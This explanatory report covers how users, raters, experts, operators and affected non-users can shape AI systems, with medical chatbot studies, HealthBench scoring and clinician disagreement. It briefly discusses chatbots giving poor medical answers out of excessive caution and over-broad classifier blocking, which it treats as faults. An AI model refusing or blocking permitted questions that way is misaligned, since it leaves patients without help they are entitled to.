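# Human Input into AI Development: The Channels and Their Limits

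## Who gives input, and where it enters development

Human input into AI development is anything people tell an AI system, or the company behind it, that can change how the system behaves. It ranges from a correction typed into a chat window to a seat on a board that can stop a project. The systems discussed here are mostly chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. A stakeholder is anyone who uses an AI system, works on it or is affected by it, including people who never use it. A channel is a route by which a person's knowledge, judgment or objection can reach a model or its developer.

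A small number of decision-makers typically make the consequential design choices in AI development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, which applies the theory of voting to AI development. They count the public at large among the stakeholders but leave out the developer, because the developer ultimately decides what the system will be. Outsiders also have trouble seeing where their input would go. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models.

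### Five kinds of people

Users know what they wanted and what happened after the conversation, but a developer can see at most the conversation. For example, it cannot see that a contract drafted with the model's help later failed in court, or that a person asking about a diet was pregnant and did not think to mention it.

Paid raters compare or score model answers. They read many answers side by side, and they know where their instructions are unclear or lead them to a bad choice. They often do not know what the work is for. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One of them, under the pseudonym Katie, had labelled images on an online marketplace for small tasks. A set of border-crossing photographs made her consider how someone might use her labels, and she later campaigned for data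 workers' rights.

Domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers, can tell when a fluent answer is wrong and which errors cause harm in practice. Many experts do this work as paid annotators, so the two categories overlap. Another interviewee, Falen, uses her clinical training in mental-health sessions for an AI company. The company lets her hand back a session that is too distressing and take a different one.

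Businesses that build on a model know their own customers and the setting where the model has to work. For example, a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model is the first to hear complaints about it. Anthropic calls such businesses operators. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, gives operators and users standing to instruct the model. Third parties have no such standing, though the model should give weight to their interests.

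Those third parties belong to the largest and least visible group, people who are affected by a system but do not use it. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of child welfare, where agencies use algorithms to help decide where a child will live. Foster children and foster families know things about a placement that no case file contains, and the paper warns that designing such systems without them, or without the caseworkers, can endanger the children. This group also includes people whose writing ends up in training data. Ajmani and her co-authors call people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one "secondary stakeholders".

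### The stages of development

Bachmann and colleagues treat the decision to build a system, made before any training, as the earliest point for collective input, since stakeholders may regard any use of AI in a given setting as harmful. Objections can also stop a project later. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Ajmani et al., 2026) lists stakeholder feedback among the factors that lead developers to abandon AI systems, whether an organisation asks for it or opponents impose it through resistance or collective action.

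Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects and filters a large amount of text, images and audio, and the model learns patterns that let it handle new material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People take part mainly by creating the data. One researcher interviewed by Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor called them "unknowing, perhaps unwilling participants".

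The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Paid workers and domain experts can write or correct these examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this later phase of training as highly labour-intensive, though developers now replace some of the labour with AI-generated text.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and training makes answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. For mathematics and code, developers also use a variant that rewards correct answers, so raters' preferences play no direct part.

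A behaviour document is a developer's written statement of how its models should act. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on its vision for the model. Public consultations seek input on this kind of document, and Anthropic thanks external reviewers for feedback on the constitution. But the constitution also provides for narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Anthropic may use some of these in training without publishing them broadly, which makes it hard for outsiders to comment on them.

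Pre-release tests measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Experts can write the questions or try to provoke bad answers. Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders to agree at the start on the measures and pass marks that would justify release. They concede that the results may still leave it unclear whether the system has passed.

The developer then combines the model with other software to make a product. That software often includes a safety classifier, an automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. When the classifier flags a biologist's harmless question (a false positive), her channel for input is an appeal, if the developer offers one.

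After release, developers study feedback and usage, then update the system through more fine-tuning or by connecting it to databases of recent facts, so they don't have to repeat all of pretraining. People give input at this stage through feedback buttons and harm reports. Eventually the developer retires the model, and people who object do so mostly through public protest. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may go back and forth between them several times.

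*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 AI projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions. Stakeholders took part in problem formulation in 85 of the projects, governance in 72 and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in 9. The sample leans toward public, civic and humanitarian projects that could be found online in English or German, so the counts don't estimate what commercial developers do. Still, even in projects selected for taking participation seriously, outsiders mostly helped set the aims and check the results, and seldom helped build the model.

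### One complaint, several routes

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. The next morning, her pharmacist tells her this advice is unsafe because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

She can tell the chatbot that its answer was bad and explain the problem as fully as she likes. It will probably apologise and correct itself within seconds. But the correction stays in that conversation. A stranger who asks the same question an hour later may get the same bad answer, unless the developer happens to select the first woman's conversation for review or training.

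If a user presses the thumbs-down button, the developer receives a record that she disliked the answer. But unless she adds a comment, the developer can't tell whether she found it rude, too long, or bad in some other way.

A paid rater might be shown a similar question with two candidate answers, one breezy and reassuring, the other with advice to call a pharmacist. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin could well prefer the first, and training would then push the model toward the worse answer.

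If the developer had asked her, the pharmacist could also turn the case into a test question with a marking rule, which the developer could put to every later model. This route preserves the medical detail and can benefit everyone who uses the model, but it is open only to people the developer invites.

If the chatbot were part of a pharmacy chain's app, the chain could change its instructions to the model that afternoon so that questions about combining drugs went to a human pharmacist. That would make only the chain's own customers safer.

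In a public consultation, the incident would appear only as a general opinion, perhaps that chatbots should take more care with medicines. The people who write behaviour documents also hear the complaint that models are too cautious. Askell and colleagues list poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the faults Claude should avoid, and their example of a medical guideline addresses a model that is too conservative. A safety classifier that blocked every mention of warfarin would have prevented the bad answer, but it would also block sensible questions from patients.

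The woman might instead report the harm to an organisation that collects such cases. Her report could go unused for months, then matter a good deal once a dozen others had described the same pair of drugs. Her father, whose health was at stake, has no account and no conversation in which he could correct the AI or press a feedback button.

### Five questions for any channel

These routes differ in who can speak, what they can express, how the channel combines many people's input, who decides, and whether contributors get a reply. Earlier frameworks partly cover these five questions, which apply to every channel. The political scientist Archon Fung classified participation by who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. Mushkani, who draws on Fung, wants every record of a participatory project to name the stage, the participants, the decisions they influenced and the mechanism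 that turned their input into decisions. Neither scheme separately covers whether contributors get a reply, without which they cannot tell whether their input was considered and rejected or never read.

How input is combined is the hardest part to see from outside, and voting theory helps here. Bachmann and colleagues write an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. They ask which properties f should have. Anonymity, a standard requirement in voting, means that the output stays the same if stakeholders swap preferences. A system that ignores everyone's preferences meets this requirement, since its output depends only on X, so a system can treat stakeholders equally without giving any of them influence.

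They also require that nobody end up worse off for having stated a preference. This can fail if a system uses what people reveal to advance its own objective at their expense. As a practical check, they propose producing the output with and without stakeholders' input and seeing which one the stakeholders prefer. For a chatbot, only someone with access to the system could run that comparison, usually the developer.

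### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is a classic work from outside computing on who decides. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and sorted its forms into eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the people they claim to involve. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Citizens may hear, speak and, at placation, advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens gain decision-making power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

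Arnstein's example of the therapy rung is directly relevant to complaints about medical advice. A father in Pennsylvania took his sick baby to a hospital, where a young doctor told him to go home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, which invited him to its child-care sessions for parents and promised that someone would telephone the hospital director. The board treated him as the one who needed correcting, and nobody investigated the hospital.

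Arnstein objected that consultation carries no assurance that anyone will take the views into account. Consultation can also go wrong earlier, when the questions are chosen. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them answered without knowing their options. Arnstein doubted that playgrounds would have ranked so high if the mothers had known that free health insurance was possible. The main example of partnership was Philadelphia, where residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also won the power to delay plans until the city had negotiated with them, but the city council kept the final veto.

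By these definitions, a developer's feedback button or opinion survey is at most consultation, and an expert panel whose advice the developer may decline is placation. The ladder ranks channels only by power, though, and input from a low rung can still change a decision. In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, said that the real world might have 150 rungs, and admitted that neither citizens nor powerholders form a single bloc. Choosing representatives is also harder for AI, because the people a chatbot affects are scattered across the world, while Philadelphia's residents lived in one neighbourhood and could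 organise. It is not at all clear who should represent people so dispersed.

### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain to it. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and revisited them in a later article of the same name. He had assumed that exit generally involves no sacrifice unless the person feels loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. In the later article, he argues that this underrates voice in some situations, such as when the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit.

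*Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's ideas, points out that voice is rich in information, whereas exit may not show precisely what is wrong. A user who cancels a chatbot subscription could be reacting to bad medical advice, a price rise or a better rival. Complaints have more force when users can leave, since the company could lose them as customers, but there are also fewer complaints, because some of the people with most to say have already gone.

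Exit is easy only for people who have somewhere else to go. A volunteer moderator interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues knew that AI companies were training models on her online community's posts. She could either accept this or leave a community that meant a great deal to her. In June 2023, Reddit moderators closed more than 8,000 of the site's forums to the public in protest at the prices Reddit planned to charge outside apps for access to its data. The closure was both a partial exit and a form of voice. Affected non-users usually have no exit at all. The father on warfarin has no subscription to cancel, and a foster child cannot switch to an agency with a different algorithm.

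## Telling a model about one's body and circumstances

A user who wants a chatbot to consider her pregnancy, her wheelchair, her husband's death or the damp in her flat can tell it. She needs no invitation, and the very next reply may be different. People use this channel widely. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

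### Where the information goes

A chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If a user mentions that she is pregnant, the model can take that into account when she asks about painkillers later in the conversation. Like the correction about warfarin and ibuprofen, this detail doesn't carry over to other users' conversations.

Memory features carry some details into the same user's later conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One covers details users explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember, such as dietary preferences. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, but not every detail of them, so a user who once mentioned a penicillin allergy can't be sure ChatGPT will remember it. Memory can also retain information users would rather not have stored. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* cites OpenAI's guidance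 that sensitive information may appear in memory if users share it.

What a user tells a model can affect its replies to other people if the developer trains on the conversation, which depends on the company's terms. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out or use Temporary Chats. But if someone who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so what a patient types into a pharmacy chain's app would normally stay out of its training.

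In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to decide whether to allow training on their conversations. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training now goes ahead unless users disable the setting. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists other cases in which the company can use a chat regardless of that setting, including when the conversation is flagged for safety or the user presses the feedback button.

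### Why the developer doesn't hear

Even when a conversation is used for training, the developer doesn't learn about the user's situation as a doctor would. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. These measures protect privacy but may also remove details about the user's circumstances that made a message informative. Training then adjusts the model to patterns across a huge number of texts, so one woman's account of how a drug affected her pregnancy is unlikely to have an identifiable effect.

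Staff can read some conversations. OpenAI limits access to authorised personnel, for purposes such as account support, legal matters and improving its models. This access doesn't mean that someone will read what a user disclosed and write back. Only the model replies, though some users expect it to pass their complaints on.

### What users leave out

Within a conversation, the model depends on the user's account of the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters. Three doctors developed ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that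 could explain each case.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

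| Model | Right level of care, from the full text | Relevant condition, from the full text | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversations with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

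The models found a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues take this drop as a sign that users left out necessary information. A larger loss came afterwards, when users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

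The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. One user with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One of them added that the headache had started suddenly, and got correct advice to seek emergency care. The other got advice from GPT-4o to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues count this as inconsistency in the model because the two messages were so similar, but a doctor would probably have asked how the headache began.

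Some users narrowed the conversation with closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one held back information to test the model's suggestions. The models also misread what users did tell them. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better on the written scenarios, but Bean and colleagues were unsure whether real users would benefit. A developer couldn't have found the problem with the usual tests. When GPT-4o simulated the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across the scenarios were unrelated to the human participants' scores.

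### Sensations, skills and unnoticed facts

Bean's participants had an advantage over real patients because someone had already put their symptoms into words. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that patients describe sensations indirectly, run symptoms together and stress things that don't matter. But written test cases tend to give exact durations and an orderly medical history.

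Everyday wording seems to do little harm on its own, though. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had 60 clinician-written cases rewritten in a patient's voice, without adding or removing facts. Six recent models then chose among four levels of care. When they had to answer with a single letter, their choice was acceptable for 81.8% of the original cases and 84.4% of the rewritten ones. When they answered the rewritten cases in prose, the figure was 78.7%, and part of that drop came from the difficulty of sorting prose into four categories. These differences are small compared with the losses in Bean's study, where facts went missing.

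Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, giving the example that people can recognize a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. The mother of a disabled boy who doesn't speak may sense from the way he moves that a seizure is coming, yet manage to type only that he "seems off". A doctor in the room could look at the boy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of a symptom-checking chatbot, acknowledges that clinicians may also draw on body language, visual assessment and an existing relationship with the patient.

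People also leave out facts because they don't know those facts matter. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, give the example of someone who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped insulin shot, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such an opening message and a usable description of the problem. Recent surgery, a long journey or a regular medicine can be as decisive and as easy to omit. Outside medicine, too, a tenant asking how to sleep better may not connect her headaches with the old gas heater in her bedroom. Telling users to be thorough has limited effect, because knowing what to include takes some of the expertise they are asking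 for.

### Whether better questions help

Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and an interview matched the final one. Patients can evidently convey a great deal in words when a trained person questions them.

Breda and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can do the same. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version let the user lead, roughly as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either from a standard medical interview or chosen by the model. The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from their own healthcare provider. On average,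 the versions that asked questions were 27.57% more accurate than the one that didn't. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is good evidence that questions help, since the participants had real symptoms, but it has gaps. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. The chatbot also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask their own questions. Above all, the study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what people did after reading it, which is where Bean's participants lost the most.

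A chatbot can ask questions and still miss the important one. Hua and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted cases, with and without an instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice. Without the instruction, 9 of 12 first replies recommended self-care before the patient had answered anything, compared with none when the instruction was included. The researchers then had another model play a patient who revealed medical facts only in answer to questions. In a case of calf pain, the long car ride that pointed to a possible blood clot came up in all six conversations. In a case of vomiting, the patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

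In Hua and colleagues' summary, the instruction listed age, location, severity, timing and danger signs, but not existing illnesses. One of Google's versions had a fixed list of questions that covered existing risk factors, and a similar list might have revealed the diabetes. Three conversations per condition are very few, and Bean's results are a reason to distrust simulated patients. Still, all the models recognised the danger once the skipped insulin was mentioned, so they had the medical knowledge but had been missing that detail about the patient.

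It also matters where in a reply the model asks its question. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, its model for free users, has become better at asking for relevant context. When Hua and colleagues sent it the vomiting message in July 2026, it asked about major medical conditions at the end of a long reply about food poisoning, fluids and bland food. A patient who felt too ill to read that far would have missed the question.

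Models seem better at sympathy than at interviewing. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in a simulated psychiatric hospital. The experts scored 4.25 for professional interviewing, and the best model scored 3.72. For expressed empathy, the experts scored 1.22 and the best model 2.16. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may therefore get a warm reply that skips the questions a psychiatrist would ask.

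Clarifying questions were also central to a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose 60 cases came from this study, found that the 52% figure was based on only four of them, each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health was also not allowed to ask clarifying questions in the test and had to answer with a single letter.

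Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time under the original rules and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message in prose. But every prose answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care, and 60% of the prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient should check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could have replied. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use. This experiment didn't test ChatGPT Health, though, so it doesn't show that the product is safe.

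### Connected records and wearables

Connected health data could spare users some of the explaining. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users in the United States link their medical records and Apple Health, which collects data from phones and watches. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it uses them. The records give the model a medication list the user might not have thought to mention. They would probably not have helped the woman who asked about ibuprofen for her father, since the records linked to her account would normally be her own.

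Records also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay listed after the patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to tell ChatGPT when something changes. So the user still has to notice what is wrong or missing.

In January 2026, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT and Claude access to his Apple Watch data and asked them to grade his heart health. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026), ChatGPT's grade ranged from F to B when he repeated the question, and it kept losing track of his age and gender. Claude gave him a C. Fowler writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his recorded resting heart rate showed big swings whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT treated the swings as a sign of his health, but Fowler could explain them because he remembered changing watches. The test used one man's data and an early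 version of the product, and OpenAI has since changed its models.

Wearables can also detect changes that people don't feel. Breda and colleagues looked at 1,546 participants whose symptoms the chatbot attributed to a respiratory infection, and found that their heart rate during sleep had shifted in the days before they described feeling ill. The researchers suggest that such a change could one day prompt a chatbot to start the conversation. But the chatbot made the diagnoses, so laboratory tests would have to confirm the link.

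OpenAI's terms for training on these conversations changed within months. Its original announcement of ChatGPT Health ruled out training on conversations held there. By June 2026, its health privacy policy allowed training on conversations that referred to connected data, depending on the user's settings, but not on the data itself. The July launch terms exclude both those conversations and the data, whatever the settings. This is better for privacy, but it also means that a patient who corrects ChatGPT's reading of her linked test results can't improve the model for anyone else.

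## Experts and people with lived experience as sources of standards

A specialist's judgment can affect every later version of a model, whereas a patient's correction usually affects only her own conversation. But the developer first has to put the specialist's judgment into a form a computer can apply. To do this, developers usually recruit experts, collect example conversations, ask the experts to list what a good answer would contain, and score models' answers against those lists. Developers can use the scores to test a model or to reward it in training.

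### How HealthBench turns judgment into points

A prominent example is HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that OpenAI published in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the doctors contributed over 11 months. Some of the conversations were generated automatically and others came from people probing models for weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, so they aren't records of real consultations.

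The doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Each describes something an answer should or shouldn't do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their points and divides by the maximum possible. OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 as the grader because doctors would need a very long time to grade every answer from every model.

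Suppose the pharmacist in the warfarin case wrote the criteria for the question about ibuprofen. The criteria and points below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | +10 | Met | Met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor before he takes any | +8 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | Not met | Met |
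| Suggests asking about a safer painkiller | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm | −9 | Not met | Met |
| Total, out of 30 | | 21 | 21 |

Both answers score 70%. The long one meets every positive criterion but says near the end that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm, which could put the father in hospital. Raising the penalty wouldn't help the pharmacist much, because the scale stops at −10. If GPT-4.1 misses the sentence about ibuprofen, the long answer scores 100%.

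The weights therefore matter a great deal, and outsiders have little to check them against. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not clearly explain why it ranks one criterion above another or formally link its criteria to medical evidence.

Other teams require evidence for their experts' criteria. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists at Chinese hospitals wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the supporting evidence, and two settled disputes. Every criterion containing a medical claim needed a traceable source, and the weights reflected clinical importance and the harm an error could do. Such careful work takes a lot of time. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that each of their 2,500 cases took one physician 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 hours to review.

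Developers can reuse criteria so that experts don't have to write a new list for every question. *Health-SCORE* condenses expert criteria into a general list that developers can use to reward a model in training. One item is that an answer should not invent clinical information the user never reported. OpenAI turns feedback from physicians into criteria. Those physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

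### What the scores have come to mean

In the first HealthBench results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. Answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 also scored higher than answers written by doctors, though OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason to take that caveat seriously. They asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases, and an independent group of physicians graded the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. A list of 30 criteria describes a fuller answer than a busy doctor would write, so the unmet criteria were probably not all omissions that would worry a patient.

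For OpenAI's later comparison, which doesn't depend on lists in the same way, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers and rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on accuracy, communication and the other qualities they considered. If that result is right, experts now set standards for systems whose written answers they prefer to their colleagues'. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that expert opinion is a poor measure of such systems because it can't easily reveal when a model has surpassed every expert. The paper calls on developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment.

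By November 2026, HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical AI, ran eight models on it, left it out for that reason, and used HealthBench Professional instead. OpenAI had released this set of 525 conversations with clinicians in April, and about a third of them came from physicians trying to make models fail. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

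*InclusionMed* offers a partial check. Among the ten models it compared by specialty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took the top two places in all six specialties on HealthBench Professional. On the paper's overall index, which averages five benchmarks, they came fourth and fifth. The two models may simply be better at answering clinicians' questions, or OpenAI may have trained its models toward the kind of answer its own physicians reward. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

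### Physicians who disagree

All of this assumes that another qualified physician would have reached much the same verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tested that assumption on 60,896 judgments by 186 of the HealthBench physicians. In each case, two or more physicians had decided whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

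Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 when two graders agree perfectly. GPT-4.1, the automatic grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. The automatic grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but these scores don't show which verdict is right when they differ.

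Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case, and most of it remains unexplained. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, but on 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording.

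A developer could avoid some disagreement by giving the experts fuller cases, although the completeness of the cases explained only about 3% of the variation. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. No physician saw the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from physicians whose own judgments would change from one week to the next.

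### Psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance

Mental health is a harder case, because no scan or blood test can show which reply was right. In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better when users showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked about self-harm or suicide, or seemed to depend on the chatbot at the expense of relationships with other people. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the general approach.

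Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses to compare the new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers on psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. On severe symptoms, GPT-5 still gave 61 undesired answers for every 100 from GPT-4o. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these results don't show how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use.

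The work also led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this is less agreement than it sounds. This disagreement also limits how well any grader, human or automatic, can match the experts. Suppose two clinicians agree 74% of the time. The best possible grader would always give the verdict that most clinicians favour. If every response divided clinicians about 85 to 15, this grader would match a randomly chosen clinician 85% of the time. If clinicians were instead unanimous on about half the responses and evenly split on the rest, it would match one only about 74% of the time. The limit is therefore somewhere between 74% and 85%, and training the grader more can't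 raise it.

OpenAI's automatic tests gave the new model higher scores than this, with 92% on mental health, 91% on self-harm and 97% on emotional reliance. But these scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own written guides to good and bad responses, and a reply that follows the guides can still seem wrong to many clinicians.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, examined why clinicians disagree. Three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0.40 is a common minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

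In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings coherently. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. If someone writes that life feels pointless, the first might give a crisis number and the second might ask what happened that day. If one rates a reply 1 out of 5 and the other 5, the average is 3, the same as for a reply that both found mediocre. A model trained on such averages could learn a compromise that neither would use with a patient. Jafari and colleagues therefore want training methods that preserve the disagreement.

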